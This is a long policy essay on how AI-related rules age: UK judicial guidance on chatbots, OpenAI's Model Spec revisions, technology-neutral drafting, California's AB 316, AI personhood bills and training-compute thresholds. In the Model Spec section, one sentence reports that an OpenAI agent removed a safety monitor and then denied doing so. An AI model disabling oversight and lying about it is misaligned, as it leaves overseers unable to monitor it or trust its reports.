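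| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | Chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" | Same words | Same words |
| Legal research | A poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify | Same | Same, with advice to check final material against authoritative sources |
| AI agents | No definition, but some tools "take actions" | Defined in the glossary | Same definition |
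| Chatbots named as examples | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Bing Chat | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Meta AI | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Meta AI |
| Confidentiality | Treat all AI tools as public until tools for courts exist | Treat public tools that way; judges receive Copilot Chat, a private tool | Same warning; no section on Copilot Chat |
| False information | AI may invent cases and quotations | Same, and the glossary defines "hallucination" | Adds that wrong answers "are not infrequent" |
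| Responsibility | Judges are personally responsible for what they issue | Same | Same, and judges must always read the underlying documents |

The confidentiality advice aged well because it stated what would make it out of date. The 2023 guidance told judges to treat every AI tool as capable of making their information public "until" tools designed for courts became available. When the judiciary gave judges Microsoft's Copilot Chat sixteen months later, the updated guidance limited the warning to public tools. The sentence on legal analysis does not state what would make it out of date.

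The judiciary seems to have carried some passages over from earlier editions without checking them. The April 2025 edition still refers to Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini more than a year earlier. When it announced the October 2025 edition, the judiciary listed additions on bias, hallucinations and confidentiality, but did not mention reviewing what the guidance says about legal reasoning.

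The sentence may also no longer cover the tools that judges use, because it mentions only public chatbots. The April edition applied all its advice to Copilot Chat as well, but the October edition dropped that section. Under the 2026 position statement, judges may use only approved tools, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The guidance does not cover whether those tools reason well.

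### Which statements lasted?

Several factual claims have become doubtful. All three editions state that public chatbots "do not provide answers from authoritative databases" and instead predict likely combinations of words. Many chatbots can now search the web and read official copies of statutes and judgments before they answer. The claim may be more accurate for judges than for other users, because approved tools must have web access disabled.

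The guidance also lists signs that a litigant has used AI, such as American spelling and unfamiliar citations. These signs identify careless use of weak models. Newer models will usually use British spelling if asked. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* reports that Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, has described some AI-generated filings as "quite cogently written".

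The warning about invented cases has held. Law360 reports that another High Court judge, Mr Justice Mellor, described an appeal by Craig Wright, who had claimed to be the inventor of bitcoin. Wright filed 900 pages of grounds that contained many cases that did not exist. The warning has lasted partly because it says only that AI tools "may" invent cases, which remains true as long as they sometimes do.

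Other statements never depended on what AI could do. Judges are personally responsible for material issued in their name, and lawyers for what they put before the court, even if a chatbot or a pupil barrister wrote the first draft. The October 2025 edition adds that AI tools "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Because this follows an instruction to read the documents, "cannot" is best read as "must not" rather than as a claim about ability.

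### Tests of AI on legal research

Six days after the October 2025 edition appeared, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published results that were hard to reconcile with it. Its *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialist legal products with a group of lawyers, who used traditional manual research, on 200 questions about US law. Accuracy, meaning a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements, made up half of the score. All four AI products scored higher than the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

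Alexi, which makes one of the AI products in the study, says its accuracy was 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports that the lawyers took 25 minutes to answer and the AI products took less than five.

Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that key companies did not take part in the study, and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. The AI products also struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. Mondaq warns that models learn from more American than Canadian legal material and may do worse on Canadian questions. The same could be true of English law.

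Models did worse on a harder test a year later. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen leading models on 413 open-ended questions about US law. Experts wrote the questions, reference answers and lists of supporting authorities. The models could search the web and case law and read the pages they found. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. Models that took more steps or cost more to run were not more accurate.

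Much of the low score is due to the grading, which counted an answer as correct only if it met every requirement and its citations checked out. Suppose Helen, a county court judge, asks a chatbot whether a landlord must repay a deposit, and gets a clear answer that cites four cases. Three are real and support the point, but the Court of Appeal overruled the fourth last year, so the whole answer fails. If an answer had to meet six requirements, and a model met each one 87% of the time independently of the others, only about 43% of its answers would be fully correct.

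The two results therefore don't show that AI got worse between 2025 and 2026, or that lawyers would score above 42.9% if graded the same way. Anthropic has released stronger models than Opus 4.8, so the best score today is probably higher.

Both tests mainly measure whether answers are right, but a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested reasoning more directly. Law students and other AI models judged how well GPT 5.4 reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, rather than whether it predicted the court's decision. The paper calls legal reasoning by AI "heavily understudied" and cites a 2025 finding that models did well at classifying and summarising legal texts but struggled with structured legal reasoning.

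### Should the judiciary keep the sentence?

People can lose their homes or their children because of a judge's mistake, so it makes sense for the judiciary to wait for strong evidence before endorsing AI for legal analysis. The available evidence is mostly American, and the best model in the harder test still got more than half of the questions at least partly wrong. Judges also need reasoning that doesn't change to suit whoever argues most skilfully. Researchers are still examining that problem, for example in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). A short, blunt warning is easier to remember than a table of test scores. If it is too pessimistic, the main downside is that some judges spend longer on research.

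But the sentence warns judges about the wrong danger. Helen's chatbot gave her an answer that was convincing and partly wrong. If she expects AI to reason badly, a well-argued answer may make her less careful, or make her think the guidance is out of date and she can also ignore its warning about invented cases. Mr Justice Mellor described the problem more accurately when he said that AI can produce "what looks like a very convincing document" full of cases that don't exist.

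In 2023, the guidance's own list of signs of AI use already included text that seems "highly persuasive and well written" but turns out to contain obvious errors. Its statement about chatbots' analysis presumably meant that the analysis does not convince a reader who checks it carefully. On that reading, the statement was fair in 2023 and is still partly true, but it no longer holds for all public chatbots.

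It also gives a poor reason for the advice. If judges should do their own legal analysis only because chatbots do it badly, they could stop once chatbots do it well. But the judiciary says in its 2026 position statement that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making", with no exception for better models. Rose also quotes a requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. These rules would make sense even if a chatbot answered every question correctly, because the public has given judges the power to decide cases.

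Replacing the sentence would therefore be better than keeping or deleting it. The judiciary could tell judges to decide legal questions themselves and warn them that AI can produce persuasive analysis with serious errors. The judiciary may not yet have its own evidence about AI's legal reasoning, since the pilots Rose describes covered jobs such as transcription, redaction, document analysis and building chronologies.

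### How OpenAI retired some of its rules

OpenAI has revised its guidance more readily. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, consists largely of instructions to the model, some of them about style. OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described default guidance on formatting, such as when to use bullet points, and on a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" manner.

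The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains why such details were included. A model could in theory work out many of them from general principles, but OpenAI thought that doing so during a conversation would be impractical and would make the model less predictable. The practicality concern depends on the model's abilities, but the predictability concern could apply to a model of any ability.

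OpenAI separated these reasons more clearly in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It wrote that some rules make up for "insufficient intelligence", and that the need for them was "becoming less true over time". For example, the Spec told earlier models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation. A model writes in order, so if it is asked for the price of 17 chairs at £43 each with a 15% discount and starts with the total, it has to give a figure before writing out any steps. Newer models learn in training to do the working first, so they don't need the instruction.

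Other rules settle questions that intelligence alone can't answer, such as which requests a model should refuse. People disagree about the answers, and OpenAI says they need a written rule to debate. It expects clear rules to matter more as models act more independently.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance so that style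 can adapt to what people prefer, but kept firmer defaults such as approaching questions objectively.

OpenAI also added rules because its models had become more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found new instructions for the model. It must not get around restrictions by delegating the forbidden task, and it must treat the side effects of its actions as real even if it seems to be in a test. These rules would have been of little use when chatbots could only write replies.

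Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in practice, but objects to one of the cuts. OpenAI removed the sections "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of the style guidance, and he argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style. If he is right, OpenAI removed a value along with rules that better models had made unnecessary.

It is too early to know whether the models' judgment can fill the gaps. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

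OpenAI had two advantages over the judiciary. It trains the models and tests them against the Spec, so it can find out when they no longer need a rule, and it had recorded why some rules existed. But OpenAI also has a reason to think well of its models, because it sells them, and the judiciary is freer to be sceptical.

### Dating a claim

The meaning of "current" depends on when someone reads it, so a factual claim that uses the word is less safe than it seems, even though the word allows for change. A judge who opens the guidance in December 2026 could take "current public AI chatbots" to mean the chatbots of that month or those of October 2025. The cover gives a date, but the date doesn't carry over when someone copies the sentence into training slides. Each new edition also applies the claim to a later date, whether or not anyone has tested it again. The US Copyright Office's phrase "current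 generally available technology" has the same weakness.

A properly dated claim includes the systems, the task and the date of the test. For example, the judiciary could write, "In a test published in October 2026, the best of thirteen AI models gave fully correct answers to 42.9% of questions about US law." That sentence will still be true in 2030, and a judge who reads it then will see that it is old, concerns American law and may not describe the chatbot she is using, which she could not learn from a claim about "current" chatbots.

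A claim about what chatbots can do still needs a scheduled review or an attentive editor to keep it current, even if it carries a date. Until it is updated, it does less harm if the instruction to judges is in a separate sentence that doesn't rely on it. The judiciary could then replace the test result every few months without reopening the question of who decides the case.

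## Can a rule avoid depending on what AI can do?

An instruction that judges must decide legal questions themselves makes sense however good chatbots become. Legislatures can try to write laws that also don't depend on what AI can do. For example, a housing law could require landlords to tell rejected applicants the reason, without mentioning AI. It would apply whether the landlord used a clerk, a credit-scoring formula or an AI agent that reads and answers applications, and switching to more capable software wouldn't exempt the landlord.

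This is technology neutrality, which has guided EU technology regulation since the late 1990s.

### The argument for neutral rules

Policy documents usually invoke technology neutrality without explaining it. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that its supporters use the term in different senses, and asked whether it was really as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, had already sorted these senses into three groups, which Craig summarises in *Technological Neutrality*. One group, about a rule's purpose, is that it should regulate the effects of what people do rather than the means they use, and that what holds offline should also hold online. Another, about side effects, is that a rule should not favour one technology over another or hold back new ones. The third, about drafting, is that laws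 should last and people should be able to understand them.

These aims can conflict. As Ojanen points out, people who want a law to last try to extend it to new technologies, while people who want to protect innovation try to restrict it. The case for neutrality as a way to make laws last has four premises:

1. A law exists to bring about or prevent some effect, such as the unfair refusal of a home.
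2. Different technologies can produce the same effect, and legislators cannot predict which ones will.
3. A law that names one technology will miss its successors until the legislature amends it, which may take years.
4. Words that describe the effect will still fit when the technology changes.

If all four are true, the law should describe the effect and leave the technology out.

The second premise is well supported. The drafters of the Vienna Convention did not foresee driverless cars, and CONTU's advisers thought creative machines too speculative to consider. The first premise works for the housing law but is less useful when the danger comes from the technology itself. Koops's account allows for this, since a rule meant to have equal effects may have to treat technologies differently.

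The fourth premise is the weakest. Birnhack argues in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* that laws often assume a particular technology even when they don't name one. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive was more neutral than Birnhack expected, but it still contained hidden assumptions about technology. The Vienna Convention had the same flaw because it required a driver. The housing law assumes that whoever rejected the applicant had a reason and can report it. A clerk usually can, but an AI agent can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it scored the application.

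### Who decides what a neutral rule means?

Broad wording lasts longer but tells people less about what they must do. Koops suggests ways to manage this trade-off, such as a general statute with more detailed rules beneath it, or a mix of abstract and concrete rules that officials review periodically.

A 2006 Canadian copyright case, *Robertson v Thomson*, shows that judges can accept the principle and still disagree about the outcome. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a newspaper could put its back issues, including articles by freelance writers, into an electronic database. The Copyright Act covers reproduction "in any material form whatever", and every judge accepted that it was neutral between media. Four judges compared the database to a stack of old newspapers on a shelf. The other five thought the newspaper had been "fragmented, submerged, overwhelmed and lost", leaving separate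 articles whose authors still had rights in them. Craig attributes the split partly to the judges' different understandings of neutrality.

The legal scholar Brad Greenberg criticised neutrality in American copyright law, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed". *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) sets out his objections. Congress cannot predict what it will cost to apply old rights to a new technology. It may also leave unclear wording in place for years because it believes a neutral law needs no updating. Judges then focus on different features of similar products. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts held them liable on different grounds. Greenberg also argues that neutrality can be a pretence, because extending old rights to new products tends to protect established businesses.

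Linford accepts most of this but rejects the charge of pretence, because Congress deliberately chose to apply the same rights to old and new technology. He also doubts Greenberg's remedy, which would limit copyright to listed categories of technology and let an agency decide whether a new product was equivalent to one of them. Courts would then have to interpret the boundaries of many categories instead of one broad right.

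Neutral rules also give more power to whoever fills in the details. The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and relies on private standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. Ojanen warns that industry dominates these bodies and that they can settle political questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, without public debate. Ojanen also cites the law professor Paul Ohm, who sees an advantage in laws that name a technology because legislators have to reconsider them more often.

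*Law Proofing the Future* argues for leaving most problems to general law and the courts. It says that legislators and agencies cannot gather enough information to regulate a fast-moving technology well, and that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The worry about company influence is reasonable, but it applies to standards committees as much as to legislatures. Courts are harder to lobby, but they can act only when someone sues, and an applicant who never learns that software misread her payslip is unlikely to sue.

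### Did neutrality make the EU's AI Act last longer?

Ojanen examined the link between neutrality and durability by reading nine policy documents about the AI Act that mention one or the other. The documents include the European Commission's 2021 proposal, the final law, a joint paper by the French, German and Italian governments, and statements from industry and civil society groups. Ojanen looked at how each document used the terms, then assessed whether the Act could cover new systems, anticipate risks and adapt its enforcement.

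The Act's broad definition of an AI system helped, but so did the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added to the 2021 proposal and which were not technology-neutral. Ojanen concludes that the Act would have been "severely outdated" without them. The three governments had objected to these rules on the grounds that the Act was meant to regulate the application of AI and "not the technology as such". Hildebrandt (2013) had already argued, in work on data protection, that technology-neutral law needs technology-specific law to fill its gaps.

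Ojanen also found that groups used the principle to support what they already wanted. Industry groups emphasised freedom to innovate, while civil society groups wanted the Act to keep protecting people's rights. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the Act violated neutrality by covering more than just machine-learning systems that nobody can interpret. Ojanen replies that singling out those systems would itself be technology-specific.

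The study is weak evidence about laws in general because it covers only one Act, and its documents show how people argued over the text, not how the rules performed. The Act had been in force for less than a year when Ojanen finished the analysis, and Ojanen calls its durability "merely potential". Ojanen judges how future-proof a provision is largely by whether it widens the Act's reach, so adding rules for another class of models was almost bound to count as an improvement. But a law could reach every new model and still require the wrong precautions. Ojanen also says the Commission can update the definition of AI by delegated act, a power the final law does not give it.

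Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. A single model's uses carry different risks and share little except technical properties, so rules for the model itself tend to be broad but shallow. They recommend regulating uses and impacts, and considering everyone whose decisions contribute to a risk.

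Their approach of regulating use looks better for unfair rejections of tenants. The landlord chose to use the software and can change how tenants are selected, whichever model the software runs on. Ojanen's argument for rules on models is stronger when a model will help anyone write malicious software. People using it for that purpose will not comply with a rule about use, and only the developer can fix the model for everyone.

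### Naming the risk instead of AI

Schuett would define a law's scope without using the term "AI". Policymakers would start with the risk they want to reduce and define the scope by the main causes of that risk. These could be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment. A law on warehouse accidents could cover any machine that moves heavy objects near people without a person steering it, regardless of whether the machine is intelligent.

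References to technical approaches are likely to become outdated fastest. When Schuett wrote in 2019, reinforcement learning was best known for programs that played games and controlled robots. Developers now use it to train leading chatbots, so a rule that refers to reinforcement learning in order to cover unpredictable robots could also cover a chatbot that helps with homework. Applications change more slowly. Landlords will still be choosing tenants in twenty years, for example. But a general-purpose model has no particular application until someone uses it, and an agent may then do a task that nobody planned.

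The capability part of Schuett's example makes scope depend on what systems can do, but it sets a minimum, whereas the hospital law in the first section set a maximum. That law counted software as AI only while it left the decision to a person, so software that improved enough to make the decision itself was no longer covered. Under Schuett's example, a machine is covered once it can act on its surroundings, and further progress won't remove it.

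If a rule covers only systems with certain minimum abilities, its drafters must know in advance which abilities matter, and a system may become dangerous in a way they didn't list. Someone also has to establish whether a system has those abilities. Wang and colleagues explain that this is hard for general-purpose models, because they have no single task to test and benchmark results are often a poor guide to real work. A minimum can also become too easy to meet. Few products in 2019 would have met a test of "able to send messages and make purchases without approval", but many AI office assistants would meet it today, and a regulator might have to supervise thousands of harmless ones.

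UNESCO chose not to give a single definition of AI in its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reasoning that any definition would have to change as the technology developed. The Recommendation focuses instead on ethically important features of AI systems. It loosely describes these systems as able to process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour.

UNESCO describes AI without defining it, which suits a document that asks governments to adopt policies and imposes no penalties. Two countries can follow it while disagreeing about whether a spam filter is AI. If a legislature used the same description to decide which companies need a licence, companies would ask the courts for a definition, and judges would have to write one.

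### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", however capable the system is. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, predicted that it would "hold up as the technology continues to evolve".

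Suppose a letting company in Sacramento tells an AI agent to fill its vacant flats. The agent decides to email the employer of an applicant, Priya, to check her salary. It confuses her with another tenant and tells the employer that she was evicted for fraud. Priya loses her job and sues the letting company, which cannot defend itself by showing that the agent sent the email on its own initiative.

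AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't make the company liable automatically, so Priya must still prove her claim, for example by showing that the company carelessly let the agent contact strangers without any checks. The company can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame the agent's developer.

The argument about foreseeability could bring the agent's abilities back into the case. The company cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect what the agent did, and it could use much of the same evidence. If courts asked whether the company could have predicted this particular email, more inventive agents would give defendants a better excuse. But courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The excuse should then get weaker over time, since companies increasingly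 know that agents take unplanned steps.

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted" and reports that some AI developers had tried to blame their systems. Supporters of general law could argue that California didn't need the statute, since existing law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as an analysis for the California Legislature (2025) notes. Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot failed in Canada without a law like AB 316. The statute probably changes few results, but it saves victims from having to argue against this defense.

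It still has to define AI, and it borrows most of the OECD's 2023 wording. Misclassifying a borderline program matters less here than under the EU's AI Act, because a company whose program fell outside the definition would gain only the chance to raise a weak defense.

AB 316 can apply regardless of what an AI system can do because it concerns who may be blamed after harm has occurred. This is harder for rules about precautions, because a regulator deciding how much testing a system needs before release has to consider what it could do. A program that only drafts emails, for example, can do less damage than one that also sends them.

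### Denying personhood and denying sentience

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, and dogs are not, although they feel pain. A law that denies personhood to AI therefore need not depend on what AI systems can do or feel. It is a status rule, like the rule that only natural persons can be inventors.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 denied personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. The legislators presumably knew that animals can suffer, so denying something personhood in these laws doesn't imply that it lacks feelings.

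The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would deny AI systems personhood and declare them "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". Nobody could "consider" them conscious or self-aware. The bill would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors or managers. Its definition of AI applies regardless of labels such as "artificial superintelligence", so a company could not avoid the law by calling its system something new. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

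The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to keep people in control of machines and thinks the law needs a clear line as AI systems behave more like humans, Fox News reports. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified for the bill, as FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows. The bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm and voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable, so a company could not shift liability to software that has no money to pay a victim.

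In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. One argument for this is that if the robot had to carry insurance, a victim could claim without first working out whether the developer, owner or user was at fault. But a legislature could require the owner to buy the same insurance, without creating a new legal person that a company might use to limit its own losses.

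The declaration about sentience is harder to defend. A legislature can decide who may own a house, but its vote doesn't affect whether a system has experiences. One could read the declaration as a legal fiction, an instruction to treat AI as nonsentient whether or not it is. Supporters could add that a judge shouldn't have to decide whether a machine is conscious to settle a dispute over unpaid rent. Even then, if researchers found good evidence that some AI system could suffer, Ohio's officials would have to disregard that evidence until the legislature changed the law.

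The bill's other provisions don't depend on the declaration. Without it, AI systems still could not marry or own property, and owners and users would still be responsible for harm. The declaration would mainly affect other laws, such as a future statute against cruelty to sentient beings.

The bill's status rules would also need interpretation as agents improve. The bill bars an AI system from serving as a manager or in a "similar role". At Priya's letting company, an agent might set the rents, choose the tenants and order the repairs, while an employee with the title of manager signs a monthly report. To decide whether the employee's title is enough to satisfy the bill, a court would have to look at what the agent does.

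## Do numerical thresholds last longer than descriptions?

A numerical threshold leaves less room for legal dispute than a term such as "manager". If a law covers every AI model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a developer can work out whether the law applies without describing what the model does. The wording of such a rule hardly goes out of date. But lawmakers choose the number as a stand-in for qualities such as danger or being among the most advanced models, and its link to those qualities can weaken within a year or two. US officials had this problem with computers long before anyone tried to regulate AI.

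### Export controls on fast computers

American companies needed a government licence to sell powerful computers to certain countries, which might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published several reports titled *Export Controls* as the licensing limit rose. In 1998 it pointed out that the rating measured raw speed, not how well a machine would do a particular job.

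| Date | Limit above which a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 MTOPS (the definition of a supercomputer) |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones in countries such as China, India and Russia |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 and 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
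| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit |

Between 1994 and 2002, the limit doubled about every fourteen months. Officials kept raising it because they expected ordinary business computers to reach it. Before the 2002 increase, the administration told Congress that computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be on the market in large numbers, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

Buyers could also link small machines together. In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* called the system "ineffective" for this reason. A buyer who couldn't get a licence for one computer above 28,000 MTOPS could buy fifteen rated at 2,000 each, for a theoretical total of 30,000. Linked machines lose some of that speed passing data to one another, but many calculations can be split well among them.

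GAO didn't accept that every increase was necessary. Its 1998 work, summarised in testimony also titled *Export Controls*, found that countries such as China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. The administration defended the July 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined those terms.

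A defence statute for the 1998 budget year let the president raise the limit but required a report to Congress on whether other countries could supply such machines, what military uses they had and how those uses might affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS focused on availability. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that the president's report did not fully meet the statute's requirements.

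Officials therefore used the delegated power to keep the threshold up to date with the market, but it is not clear that the threshold still matched the danger. If a 30,000 MTOPS machine helped a country to design a warhead in 1998, an equally fast machine helped just as much in 2002, when anyone could buy it without a licence. Officials may have been right that they could no longer stop such sales, but that was a reason to stop controlling the machines and did not show that they had become harmless.

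### Counting operations in training

AI laws instead set their thresholds by the total number of operations used to train a model, however fast the computers were, so a developer can't stay under the limit by linking many small machines.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Revenue test | What follows | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | None | Reports to the government | The Commerce Secretary |
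| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | None | Risk assessment, testing, security and incident reports | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for "large" developers | Public reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | The legislature, with advice from a yearly review |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology changes, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is much quicker than passing a new law, and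 quicker than the five years it took to let cars brake by themselves under the Vienna Convention.

An official's power to change a threshold lasts only as long as the law or order that grants it. A presidential order allowed the US Commerce Secretary to change the American threshold, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties. A start-up that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must still report serious safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with later laws in New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

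Members of Congress considered a broader exemption in a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft applied its revenue test to every frontier developer, with a lower threshold of $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would not have counted as a frontier developer. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the representatives behind the draft, later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan's office describes as a "national, risk-based framework" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

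Revenue is easy to check, and better algorithms don't reduce it. It is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to write safety reports, but a poor measure of danger because it is only weakly related to what the company's newest model can do.

### Which way should the number move?

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time because developers spend more on their largest training runs and also find ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

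A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year takes log *r* / log *g* years to grow by a factor of *r*. Suppose a legislature wants to cover only models well beyond today's, so it sets the limit at three times the compute used in the largest training run to date. If that record grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, close to its pace from 2010 to 2024, it will pass the limit after log 3 / log 4.5 = 0.73 years, or about nine months, which is less time than many legislatures would need to pass the bill.

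The second trend is the fall in the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁴ after 2.1 years. The fall may be faster. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compared models' abilities with the compute used to train them, estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the same tenfold drop takes about fifteen months.

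Suppose a legislature is worried about one ability, such as breaking into a water company's control system. The largest model in the world, trained with 10²⁵ operations, has just acquired that ability, so the legislature sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

| Time since then | Largest training run | Compute needed for the ability, falling threefold a year | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
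| Start | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 years | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

After two years, the threshold covers models that are far from the most advanced and misses models that can attack the water company. In Schuett's terms, it has become over-inclusive for one purpose and under-inclusive for the other. The legislature must raise the number to cover only the leading models, but lower it to cover every model that can attack the water company.

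Anyone who can change a threshold therefore needs to know what it is for. The EU's AI Act leans towards covering whichever models are most advanced at the time. It ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its threshold is meant to reflect the state of the art. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold over time, as American officials did with computers, even though models that fall below it would be as capable as before. The Commission can still cover dangerous models below the threshold by designating them.

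### Models that pushed the frontier below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed much larger training runs.

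California's law counts the computation used in later training, such as reinforcement learning, as well as in the initial run. Anthropic's count appears to include later training too, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If so, most of the year's Claude models were not "frontier models" under a law written for the most powerful AI. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and one commenter on the post thinks its largest models are probably above it. But a company that kept every model just below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

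The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of these models, but critics object that it is too low. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposal for a 10²⁵ cutoff in the United States. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times more, so the cutoff would burden small developers and help rich ones.

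McCandlish's disclosure weakens this argument. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations uses less than ten times the proposed cutoff. If such models can advance the state of the art, a threshold near 10²⁷ would miss them. Sacks has a better point about cost. The price of a given amount of computation keeps falling, so more small companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations. California's revenue test addresses that complaint more directly than a higher threshold would.

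### Work done after training

A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses while answering. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed developers would make models more capable by enlarging pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. By then, developers were turning to "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem at length before it replies.

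The effect can be large even if the model doesn't change. A model might find a working attack on the water company's system in 10% of its attempts. If it makes twenty independent attempts and can test each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Its legal status stays the same because the number of operations used to train it hasn't changed.

Running a trained model costs money each time, which limits how many people can use it heavily. A regulator could try to count the computation used, but the amount depends on the user and the task. One customer might run the model for ten seconds and another for a week, so the developer cannot give a single figure in advance, as it can for training.

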